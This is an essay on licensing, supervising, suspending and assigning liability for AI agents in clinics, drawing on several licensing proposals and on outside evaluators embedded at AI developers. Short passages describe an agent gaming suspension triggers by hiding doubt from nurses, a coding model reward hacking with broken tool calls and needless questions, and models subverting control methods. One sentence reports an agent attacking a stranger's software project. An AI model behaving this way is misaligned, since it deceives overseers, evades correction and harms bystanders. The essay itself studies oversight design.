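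Those testers were like a supervisor who has a bad feeling about a resident with excellent scores. A clinic could write a rule for this situation. For example, if an experienced reviewer feels uneasy about a release but can't explain why, the clinic could delay it until somebody has looked into the concern.

The comparison with the VA's delays isn't entirely fair, because a hospital has to establish facts about a person who has rights and a career. OpenAI also had the old version ready to restore, an option no hospital has with a surgeon. But rollback doesn't undo the advice a model has already given, so a clinic that rolls back its agent also has to search the logs for patients who received faulty replies and contact them.

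### Triggers and responses for an agent

Proposals for medical AI include similar powers. Under the licensing scheme summarised in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, a hospital could revoke one of a system's privileges or switch the system off when it missed a set threshold. A licensing board could put the system on probation, require repairs, or suspend its licence everywhere. Xu and colleagues describe a system's autonomy as a permission that people can revoke. Their grounds for restricting or suspending it include repeated overrides by clinicians, declining performance, bias against a group of patients, and safety events. They want the triggers defined beforehand and a named owner for every safeguard. Neither proposal specifies how large a decline should trigger which response.

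For the message-answering agent, the clinic could use rules like these:

| Trigger | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| The monitoring chart raises an alarm, but no patient has come to harm | A nurse reads every reply the same day (level 3) |
| Nurses' corrections cluster on one type of test | The agent stops answering messages about that test |
| The agent misses an urgent symptom or reveals another patient's result | A nurse approves every reply before it goes out (level 2), and the vendor hears the same day |
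| The agent acts outside its permissions or misreports its own work | The clinic suspends all its tasks |
| The vendor reproduces a serious fault in a clean copy | The vendor stops that version, or the affected task, at every clinic |

When an agent makes errors of skill, the clinic should usually restrict it only on the affected task, because an agent that misreads thyroid results may still read cholesterol results correctly. The clinic should respond more broadly to dishonesty, since it relies on the agent's own account of its work in every task. Utah's agreement with Nolla has a simpler rule, under which a doctor must again review every prescription after any serious adverse event.

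A clinic can also suspend an agent on weaker evidence than it would need for a doctor. Let *q* be the probability that a suspected fault is real, *H* the harm it would do each day, and *C* the daily cost of suspending the agent during the investigation. Suspension is worthwhile if

*qH* > *C*

For a doctor, *C* includes lost income and damage to her reputation, even if the investigation clears her. That is the main reason she has a right to a hearing. For an agent, *C* is mostly nurses' time, longer waits for patients and the vendor's lost revenue. The vendor may deserve a hearing too, but the hearing can take place while the agent is off.

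Rollback is harder for an agent with a memory than it was for GPT-4o. If the clinic restores last month's model but keeps this month's notes, the old model will read whatever the faulty one wrote. If it restores last month's notes as well, it loses useful newer ones, such as a patient's request that nobody leave messages on her home phone. The clinic needs dated copies of the model, instructions, tools and memory, and someone has to review the newer notes before putting any back. The clinic should also test the old version on its stored cases before using it, because the laboratory or the guidelines may have changed since.

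### Restoring permission

The clinic should restore permission only after someone has found the cause of the failure. If a repair fixes only the known example, the fault may still appear in a slightly different message. Engineers can check by testing many variations of the original message, including some that put the urgent symptom in a different place or describe it in slang.

The agent then returns to close supervision and moves up again. How long this takes depends on how rare the fault was. If it affected one reply in 500, the clinic needs about 1,500 clean replies before it can be 95% confident that the fault isn't still occurring at that rate. If the clinic knows what triggers the fault, it can shorten this with staged messages. If nobody can find the cause, a nurse should keep approving the replies, even if the agent performs well.

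The record of faults should stay with the product when the vendor releases a new version. Otherwise a vendor could answer each problem with an update and start again with a clean record, much as a doctor can by moving to another state. Five minor faults in five versions would look like isolated events, when they might be evidence that the vendor doesn't test its updates properly. The clinic can still restart the count of supervised cases after a large update, because the new version is unproven, but the vendor's history should affect how much proof the clinic demands.

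### One fault in every copy

When a surgeon makes a serious mistake, nobody suspends the other surgeons who trained at the same hospital. An AI agent's mistake, however, may come from the version that every clinic uses, or from something local, such as its memory or a badly connected tool.

Engineers can often find out whether a fault is shared by sending the same message to a clean copy of the same version, without the clinic's notes. If the clean copy makes the same mistake, the fault is shared. One attempt isn't enough if the agent's answers vary. A fault that appears in 10% of attempts has a 12% chance of not showing up in 20 of them (0.9²⁰), so testing for a rare but dangerous fault takes many more attempts. If the clean copy never makes the mistake, the engineers can add the clinic's notes and tools one by one until it does.

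A fault shared by every clinic's agent is also easier to detect, provided that the clinics report to one another. Suppose 100 clinics use the agent, each sends 50 replies a day, and one reply in 5,000 contains a particular dangerous error. Each clinic reviews 10% of its replies and notices half of the errors it reads. A single clinic would catch the error about once every five and a half years and would probably think it was a fluke. Together, the 100 clinics would catch it about once every 20 days, so a vendor that acted on the third report would act after about two months. By then about 60 patients would have received the error, which is far too many, but far fewer than if each clinic had kept its reports to itself.

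After that, one decision can stop every copy, but people would suddenly have to answer 5,000 messages a day. If the error occurs only in replies about potassium, it is better to send those messages to nurses at every clinic and let the agent answer the rest. Switching to another vendor's product may not help, because both products may run on the same rented model. A clinic should find out which model its backup uses before it needs the backup.

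### Whom does withdrawal deter?

Fear of losing her licence helps keep a doctor careful, but an agent has no career to protect, so losing its permission may not teach it anything. Withdrawing permission still protects patients from the agent's next reply, and that would justify it even if it deterred nobody.

The developer can be deterred, since it loses money when customers switch its product off. How strongly it is deterred depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a developer could save $1 million by skipping some tests, and a suspension would cost it $10 million. If skipping the tests leads to a suspension 5% of the time, the expected cost is $500,000, and a company that cared only about money would skip them. If better monitoring raises the chance to 20%, the expected cost is $2 million, and the same company would run the tests. A severe penalty therefore achieves little in a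 system like the one for doctors, where many hospitals report nobody.

Severe penalties can also discourage reporting. Because a report does so much damage to a doctor, hospitals have a reason to keep suspensions under 30 days. A vendor that expects to lose every customer after disclosing one fault has a similar reason to hide faults. Automatic triggers based on the clinic's own records avoid some of this problem because they don't depend on the vendor to report faults.

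It is safer to train the agent on the mistakes that lead to suspensions and keep the suspensions themselves out of its score. An agent that loses marks for each suspension could learn to avoid the triggers without avoiding the errors, for example by wording doubtful advice so that nurses don't notice the doubt. Cursor found a similar problem when its coding model learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it expected to fail.

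### When staff can't take the work back

All of these responses assume that somebody can do the agent's work while it is suspended. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues give a reason to doubt this in their 2025 study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to spot polyps. Afterwards the doctors did some examinations with the system and some without it, depending on the date. The researchers compared only examinations done without the system, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

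Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true effect could be small or very large. If the drop is real, doctors who had done thousands of colonoscopies got noticeably worse at finding adenomas within months.

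The study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else that changed over the winter, such as the workload or the kinds of patients, could have affected the result. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the doctors had lost skill or had become less attentive on days when no system was helping them. This matters because attention might return within a day of switching the system off, while a lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Spotting small growths on a moving image is also quite different from answering messages, so the effect may not be the same size for nurses.

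The number of staff may be a more immediate problem than their skill. Suppose the agent sends 200 replies a day and a nurse needs two minutes to check each one. Returning to level 2 would take almost seven hours of nursing time a day. If nurses had to write the replies themselves, at six minutes each, the work would take 20 hours a day, or about three nurses. A clinic that has used the agent's success to cut its nursing staff can't follow its own suspension rules, and its managers will be under pressure to decide that the fault isn't serious.

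The clinic can treat this as a condition of the agent's permission. Nurses keep answering some messages themselves, perhaps one in 20, without seeing a draft. A doctor compares these replies with the ones nurses wrote during the silent stage, before the agent had sent anything. Twice a year the clinic switches the agent off for a day without warning the nurses and counts the messages still unanswered that evening. Newly hired nurses need more practice than this, because they may never have done the work without an agent.

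Regular practice by nurses gives up some of the savings from using the agent. It may also give some patients slower or worse answers if the agent is better than the nurses. A clinic might reasonably accept some loss of skill with routine cholesterol results, since most of those messages can wait a few days. Nurses should practise most on messages that may contain an urgent symptom, because the clinic can't accept the same loss of skill there.

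## Who should certify, and who answers for harm

The rules described so far leave one clinic to define its agent's task, count the supervised cases, test each update and decide when to switch the agent off. Few clinics have the staff for all this, and a clinic that depends on its agent is not a neutral judge of it. Hospitals share the work of certifying doctors with examiners, licensing boards and specialty boards. American regulators have treated medical AI as a kind of device, but several groups have proposed an arrangement similar to the one for doctors.

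### Early proposals

In *Dr. AI, Where did you get your degree?* (2018), Raff, Lantzy and Maier of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton made an early proposal covering software that keeps learning after release. They compared its training data to a medical school and wanted an accreditor to check how developers collect and prepare the data. They had seen the need for such checks while organising a contest to measure heart function from MRI scans. Details about the hospital that labelled a scan had no diagnostic value but strongly predicted one of the heart measurements, so a model could have scored well partly by recognising hospitals.

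After release, a board of experts would judge the software by its patients' outcomes, require updates when medical standards changed, and withdraw products that did harm. Software would gain independence task by task, as doctors do, but some products would always be tools. The weakest part of Raff and colleagues' argument is their claim that monitoring would be easy because learning software already measures the outcomes it learns from. The software measures whatever its developer chose to score, and Cursor's coding model scored better as it asked more and more needless questions.

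Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, used a different model, the nurse practitioner. These are nurses with advanced training who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. Some American states let them practise independently, some require a written agreement with a doctor, and others put them under a doctor's direction. Morrell and colleagues proposed the same three arrangements for AI products, and wanted the FDA to choose between them:

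| Arrangement | What the doctor does | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nothing | Only the lowest-risk products |
| Collaborative protocol | Decides which functions to switch on and how much to check | At least this much for serious conditions |
| Supervisory protocol | Approves every decision before it takes effect | Always for critical conditions |

A doctor with a collaborative protocol for software that diagnoses ear infections and prescribes antibiotics might check every tenth prescription and all prescriptions for children. She would have to work at the practice that uses the software, practice in the same specialty, and be trained to oversee it. Morrell and colleagues wanted a named doctor partly because makers and hospitals report so few problems with devices. The FDA estimates that only 0.5% of incidents are reported to it.

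They cite a review of research on nurse practitioners, which found that independent practice improved access to care without lowering its quality. They predict similar benefits from independent AI. But the nurses in that research had accredited training and professional certification. The research supports giving independence to practitioners who have shown they can handle it, but it can't show which AI products have done so.

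Their rule for learning software also has a gap. The FDA would reconsider a product's level of supervision only if a change both fell outside the maker's agreed plan and gave the product a new intended use. An update that made the ear infection software less reliable with the same infections would not change its level of supervision.

### The Bressman plan

Shachar later wrote a more complete proposal, *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, with Eric Bressman, an internist at the University of Pennsylvania, and two other researchers (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues, 2025). At the time, Congress was considering the Healthy Technology Act, a bill to let AI systems prescribe drugs without a human's approval. They thought it might still be too early for AI systems to practice independently, but wanted them to be licensed much as states license clinicians.

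*From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarises the reasons for thinking that device rules don't suit generative AI. The rules assume that a product stays the same, has a narrow use that fits on a label and comes from a single manufacturer. A general model can do far more than any label could list, and one company may have built it, another adapted it and a third supplied its add-ons.

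The plan, as Penn LDI sets it out, has a counterpart for each stage of a doctor's career:

| Part | What happens to an AI system |
|---|---|
| National examinations | It has to pass technical tests of competencies defined in advance |
| "Residency" | It works under supervision in nationally accredited "implementation centers" |
| Scope of practice | Its licence lists the functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy, and guides how clinicians supervise each one |
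| Local privileges | Each hospital's AI committee decides which of those functions it may perform there, and monitors the results |
| Annual retesting | It repeats updated tests for every competency, and the board reviews reports on its clinical performance |
| Discipline | A board investigates complaints, imposes penalties and publishes a register of disciplined models and their repair plans |
| Liability | The supervising clinician and the institution answer for high-risk or restricted functions, and the developer for lower-risk functions with more autonomy |

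Bressman and colleagues would ideally put a new federal board in charge. The FDA could keep assessing products before release, so that developers wouldn't need to apply to 50 states. Health systems with experience of AI would run the residencies, and state medical boards could handle discipline under a federal coordinator.

This would reduce the work for the clinic whose agent answers patients' messages. The clinic could start from a licence to explain routine blood tests to adults, then grant privileges only for cholesterol results. It could also look up the model's past faults. That would improve on the National Practitioner Data Bank, which patients can't search for their own doctor's name.

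However, the licence would cover only the base model, and the clinic's agent also has its own instructions, tools and memory. Much of what could go wrong would come from those additions, so the hospital committee would have the hardest job in the plan, with fewer resources than the national board. Annual retesting would also miss most of the changes described earlier, unless the board added a check after each update.

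### What the licensing camp said in 2026

Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, criticises Utah's pilots and calls the state's approach a "haphazard template". He describes a pattern in which companies choose their own benchmarks, persuade regulators that these are adequate, and promise to study performance after release. He compares it with American medicine before the Flexner Report of 1910, which exposed how widely the quality of medical schools varied. States still grant medical licences, but they all rely on much the same national requirements. Bressman wants a central authority to set such requirements for AI, and notes that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative model.

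Twelve days later, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published their own licensing plan in *JAMA*. Bergman explained it in a joint interview with Bressman for Penn LDI. Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, whose certificates would bind the states. States would handle scope, supervision and enforcement, but would not certify competence. Bergman gives the example of a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. An AI system would first pass examinations, then see a set number of patients there while clinicians reviewed its cases. Its first licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe alone, and would need renewing every year or two.

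The two plans differ on examinations. Bergman's would require a score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the national licensing examination, plus any relevant specialty examination. Bressman had just written that passing a board-style examination is "no longer a meaningful benchmark", because a model can do very well on it and still invent facts, flatter patients or answer the same question differently on different days. In Medscape's *Should The FDA Require "Clinical Licensure" of AI Tools For Doctors?*, Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist, similarly describes a "fragile frontier", where a model excels at one test and fails badly at another.

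In the study of newly trained hospital doctors, examination scores predicted how many of their patients died, which seems to support Bergman. But an examination can predict performance on things it doesn't test only if the abilities tend to go together. A doctor who knows why a high potassium level is dangerous has usually also spent years finding such results in messy records and ringing worried patients about them. A model may have the same knowledge without those practical skills. A poor score would still be a good reason to reject a system, so an examination is useful as a first hurdle. Passing it should not shorten the supervised period that Bergman's plan also requires afterwards.

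### Objections to a licence

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye call the Bressman plan "a clever thought experiment" in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published with it. They like the plan's flexibility but think existing rules can handle many single-purpose products. They also expect that a central regulator will still have to look for potential harms before release, which the plan allows for by keeping the FDA involved. They leave open who would take responsibility for an AI system's decisions, and whether anyone could build boards with enough expertise to license it.

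State medical boards would find it easier to judge supervising doctors than AI systems. Morrell and colleagues would mostly have boards judge the supervising doctor, which they already know how to do, though even this might require more staff and knowledge. Bressman and colleagues would have them handle complaints about the AI system itself. A board would then need engineers and access to logs to decide whether a vendor's repair had removed a fault or only hidden it. Boards have also been slow to act against doctors whose own hospitals had restricted them, which is a reason not to give them a harder task. FSMB (2026) has planned a workgroup to identify good practice for boards on AI, including what oversight a practitioner should provide.

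Some states have meanwhile given the decision to somebody else. According to slides from the Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference, *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, Delaware, Kansas, Texas and Utah had enacted trial schemes for healthcare AI by June 2026, and seven more states had bills pending. In Utah, the state's AI office made the decision, not the medical board. In July, 11 organisations asked the boards' national federation to urge boards to oppose AI prescription renewals until their legality and safety had been reviewed (Public Citizen, *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards*, 2026).

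Licensing could also put states in conflict with the FDA. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, declares autonomous clinical AI to be a professional service "rather than a federally regulated commercial device". ALEC, a group that drafts bills for state legislators, has published a model bill with nearly identical wording. Giving a product another name doesn't remove it from a federal definition, and Bressman thinks that Utah's use of Doctronic already fits the FDA's definition of a device. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2025) suggests that federal rules could ensure that a product is safe and effective enough to sell, while state licensing law limits its use in practice. Drug regulation already works roughly this way, with the FDA approving the drug and the state licensing the doctor who prescribes it.

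A licence might also give software undeserved credibility. Patients may assume that a "licensed" system has met the same requirements as their doctor. At least one state has acted on a similar worry by prohibiting chatbots from using the title "nurse", according to Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025).

The Cicero bill would license AI services as "an independent, new class of healthcare provider" and presume that they are authorised unless someone identifies a specific risk. Private insurers could not refuse to pay for necessary care just because a licensed AI service had provided it. The state would have 90 days to decide on a complete application. Only four of the nine advisory board members would be clinicians, and the governor could dismiss any member without giving a reason.

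But even this bill gives the licence to the company that operates the software. This largely answers the worry about standing, because a company can hold a licence, pay damages and attend a hearing without anyone calling its software a doctor. Supporters of licensing would lose little by adopting the same rule and banning professional titles for software.

### Improving device regulation

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, wants to improve the present system, which he thinks relies far too much on clinicians to catch software's mistakes. Most clinicians have neither the time nor the training, and they often fail to notice that a model is biased even when it comes with tools meant to expose the bias. Small hospitals can't rely on local testing instead, because they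 can't afford the staff.

Price wants the FDA and medical organisations to evaluate AI systems with as little help from clinicians as possible, as if the systems would be used in places with hardly any medical expertise. After release, experts would audit random samples of the systems' work. Where clinicians stay involved, he wants them to have a clear and limited job.

His criticism also applies to the Bressman plan, which would rely on a supervising clinician for the most dangerous functions. Emanuel goes further in an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, where he expects that human oversight may make results worse as models become more accurate. If he is right, a licence that requires permanent supervision could harm patients, and regulators would have to compare the system alone with the supervised system before choosing between them.

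Price's approach is practical because the FDA already exists, whereas a national licensing board would need an act of Congress. Bressman doubts that the FDA is strong enough at following products after release. Random audits would help with that if they had funding, but they would not replace local privileges, because a national sample may contain almost nothing from a particular clinic. The best approach might be for the FDA to test the software alone and for hospitals to decide, task by task, what it may do for their patients.

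### Who pays when a patient is harmed

At present the clinician usually answers for what she does with an AI tool. *Large language models in nephrology* describes this as the standard view and concludes that doctors must not follow a model's advice blindly. Holding the doctor responsible makes sense when she reads the advice and decides for herself, but much less sense once the system acts alone. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) warns that clinicians could become liable for outcomes they can no longer control.

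Tobey reports in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* that American courts have almost universally refused to recognise "software malpractice". They hold doctors, lawyers and engineers to professional standards, but not the people who write programs. A patient who wants to sue the developer would therefore have to rely on other grounds, such as a defective product or a broken contract.

The law on supervising nurse practitioners offers a partial precedent. Morrell and colleagues explain that a doctor can be liable if she supervises a nurse practitioner inadequately, or if the nurse works outside the approved scope or makes a wrong diagnosis. Nobody knows how courts would apply these rules to a doctor who supervises software. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, describes benefits of certifying surgeons for specific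 AI tools. Such certification could add to clinicians' burden, because a surgeon who used a tool without the certificate and didn't tell her patient might be liable for a resulting harm even if she had operated well.

Bressman and colleagues would shift liability to developers as autonomy grows. This is fair in principle, but it gives developers a reason to keep supervision in name only. Suppose one prescription renewal in 100,000 leads to a $500,000 claim. Claims would then average $5 per renewal, compared with $10 for a doctor's check.

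| Arrangement | Cost of checking, per renewal | Expected claims against the developer, per renewal |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor checks every renewal | $10 | $0 |
| A doctor checks 5% and carries the liability for all | $0.50 | $0 |
| The system works alone | $0 | $5 |

The developer does best in the second row, where a doctor answers for 19 renewals she never saw for each one she checked. If she understood the risk, she or her insurer would charge for it, but she may not know the error rate, which the developer knows.

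Liability would be fairer if it followed control over the particular case. If a nurse approves a reply with an obvious mistake, the clinic would answer for her review, as it does for her other work. The clinic would also answer for loading the wrong laboratory's normal ranges. The vendor would answer for faults in the model, updates it didn't disclose, and every reply it advised the clinic not to check. Several parties could share the blame for one error, and the agent's logs would often show what each had done.

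None of this helps a patient if the responsible company cannot pay damages. Raff and colleagues thought that developers might need a form of malpractice insurance, and Dattani expects clear liability rules to make an insurance market possible. The Cicero bill would require cover equivalent to a doctor's, but it would also limit damages for pain and other non-economic losses during a company's two-year trial period. Patients would therefore bear more of the risk when the least is known about the product.

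### The certifier's conflict of interest

Teaching hospitals judge trainees whose labour they need. A programme that holds a resident back has to find more hours of supervision, and one that dismisses her has a gap in its rota for months. These pressures may contribute to the failure to fail described earlier, although the studies of it mostly recorded supervisors' personal discomfort. Medicine limits this conflict of interest by having outsiders write the examinations and accredit the programmes. But those outsiders seldom see the resident with patients, so they depend on the programme director to report how she performs there.

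AI developers have a stronger interest in getting their systems certified, and fewer outsiders to restrain them. They sell the system, choose many of its tests and hold most of the data on how it behaves. Utah's pilots began with Doctronic's own doctors grading its system.

The licensing plans would reduce this conflict but introduce others. An implementation centre would not own the AI system, but a health system that was short of nurses would benefit from clearing it, much as a teaching hospital benefits from clearing a resident. An office funded by developers' fees would depend on the companies it certifies, although such fees already fund part of the FDA's work. Leaving certification to the buyer is a problem too, because the buyer has often already decided that it wants the product. The Joint Commission and an industry coalition have issued guidance on using AI in medical care, and the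 Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) reports that most of the burden of complying with it falls on individual facilities.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In late 2026 two leading developers let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Apollo Research had argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every place it uses a model, and evaluators can't check those procedures by testing the model from outside.

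Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a six-member team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The team has company equipment and desks. Anthropic said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

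| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Anthropic's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| What evaluators can examine | Much of what employees can | Agreed areas of training, testing and internal use | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Who controls publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions | Apollo publishes; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Transluce publishes, on the same terms |

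OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators are narrower than its chief executive had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out that Sam Altman had said he would grant "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same complaint but praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Six staff from Apollo, one of the evaluators, will look for signs that models try to subvert the methods meant to control them. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says it insisted on the right to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work.

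Two METR reviews of Anthropic show the value of letting an outside reviewer publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depend on redacted evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, but the review drew only on the company's own internal report. With greater access, METR saw far more but could publish less of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on that evidence.

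A reader of that report, like a licensing board with a programme director's letter, has the verdict of someone who was there but can't check most of the reasons for it. So the evaluator's independence matters a great deal.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before the arrangement began, argues that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify it. He also rejects Anthropic's comparison with the government supervisors who work inside banks, because a bank can't send its supervisors away, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

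The point about revocable access is hard to answer without a law that guarantees access. There is now a little evidence that METR is independent. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would probably have left that out. But the disagreement was mild, and a finding that would delay a profitable release would be a much better test.

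These evaluators study severe risks from the most advanced models, so they won't check whether a clinic's agent explains potassium results properly. But they could tell the clinic things that no hospital can find out alone, such as what the training rewarded and whether the developer had trained the model against its own monitors. A licensing board could make such inspections a condition of the licence, so that a developer that refused them would lose it.

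### Agents outside medicine

An agent sold to handle refunds has no national examination to take and no board to hear complaints about it, but much of the Bressman plan would still work. A shop that uses it can list what the agent may do, supervise it for a period, grant permission one task at a time, retest it and keep a record of its faults. The shop needs only work that can be reviewed and a person able to judge it.

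The standard is harder to supply. When a patient sues a doctor, the court asks what a competent doctor would have done, and other doctors can testify about that. A shop has to write its own standard. It could start with its refund policy and several hundred past cases, and have two experienced managers decide each case separately. The cases they agree on can go into the agent's test. If they disagree about a type of case, the shop has no standard for it yet and should leave those cases to a person.

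Outside medicine, who should certify an agent depends largely on who would suffer from its mistakes. A shop loses money when its agent grants bad refunds, so it has good reason to test the agent honestly. An agent with access to the open internet can harm people who never agreed to use it, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it attacked a stranger's software project. Neither the developer nor the customer bears all of that harm, so an outside body should decide how much freedom such an agent gets, perhaps through the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues proposed.

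Where no profession or regulator is ready to certify these systems, an insurer might. It would lose money if it approved a dangerous agent, and it can refuse cover without waiting for a new law. At first it would have little data on past losses and might set its prices badly. But it would probably charge less for an agent with a long record of supervised work, which would give developers a reason to collect such records.
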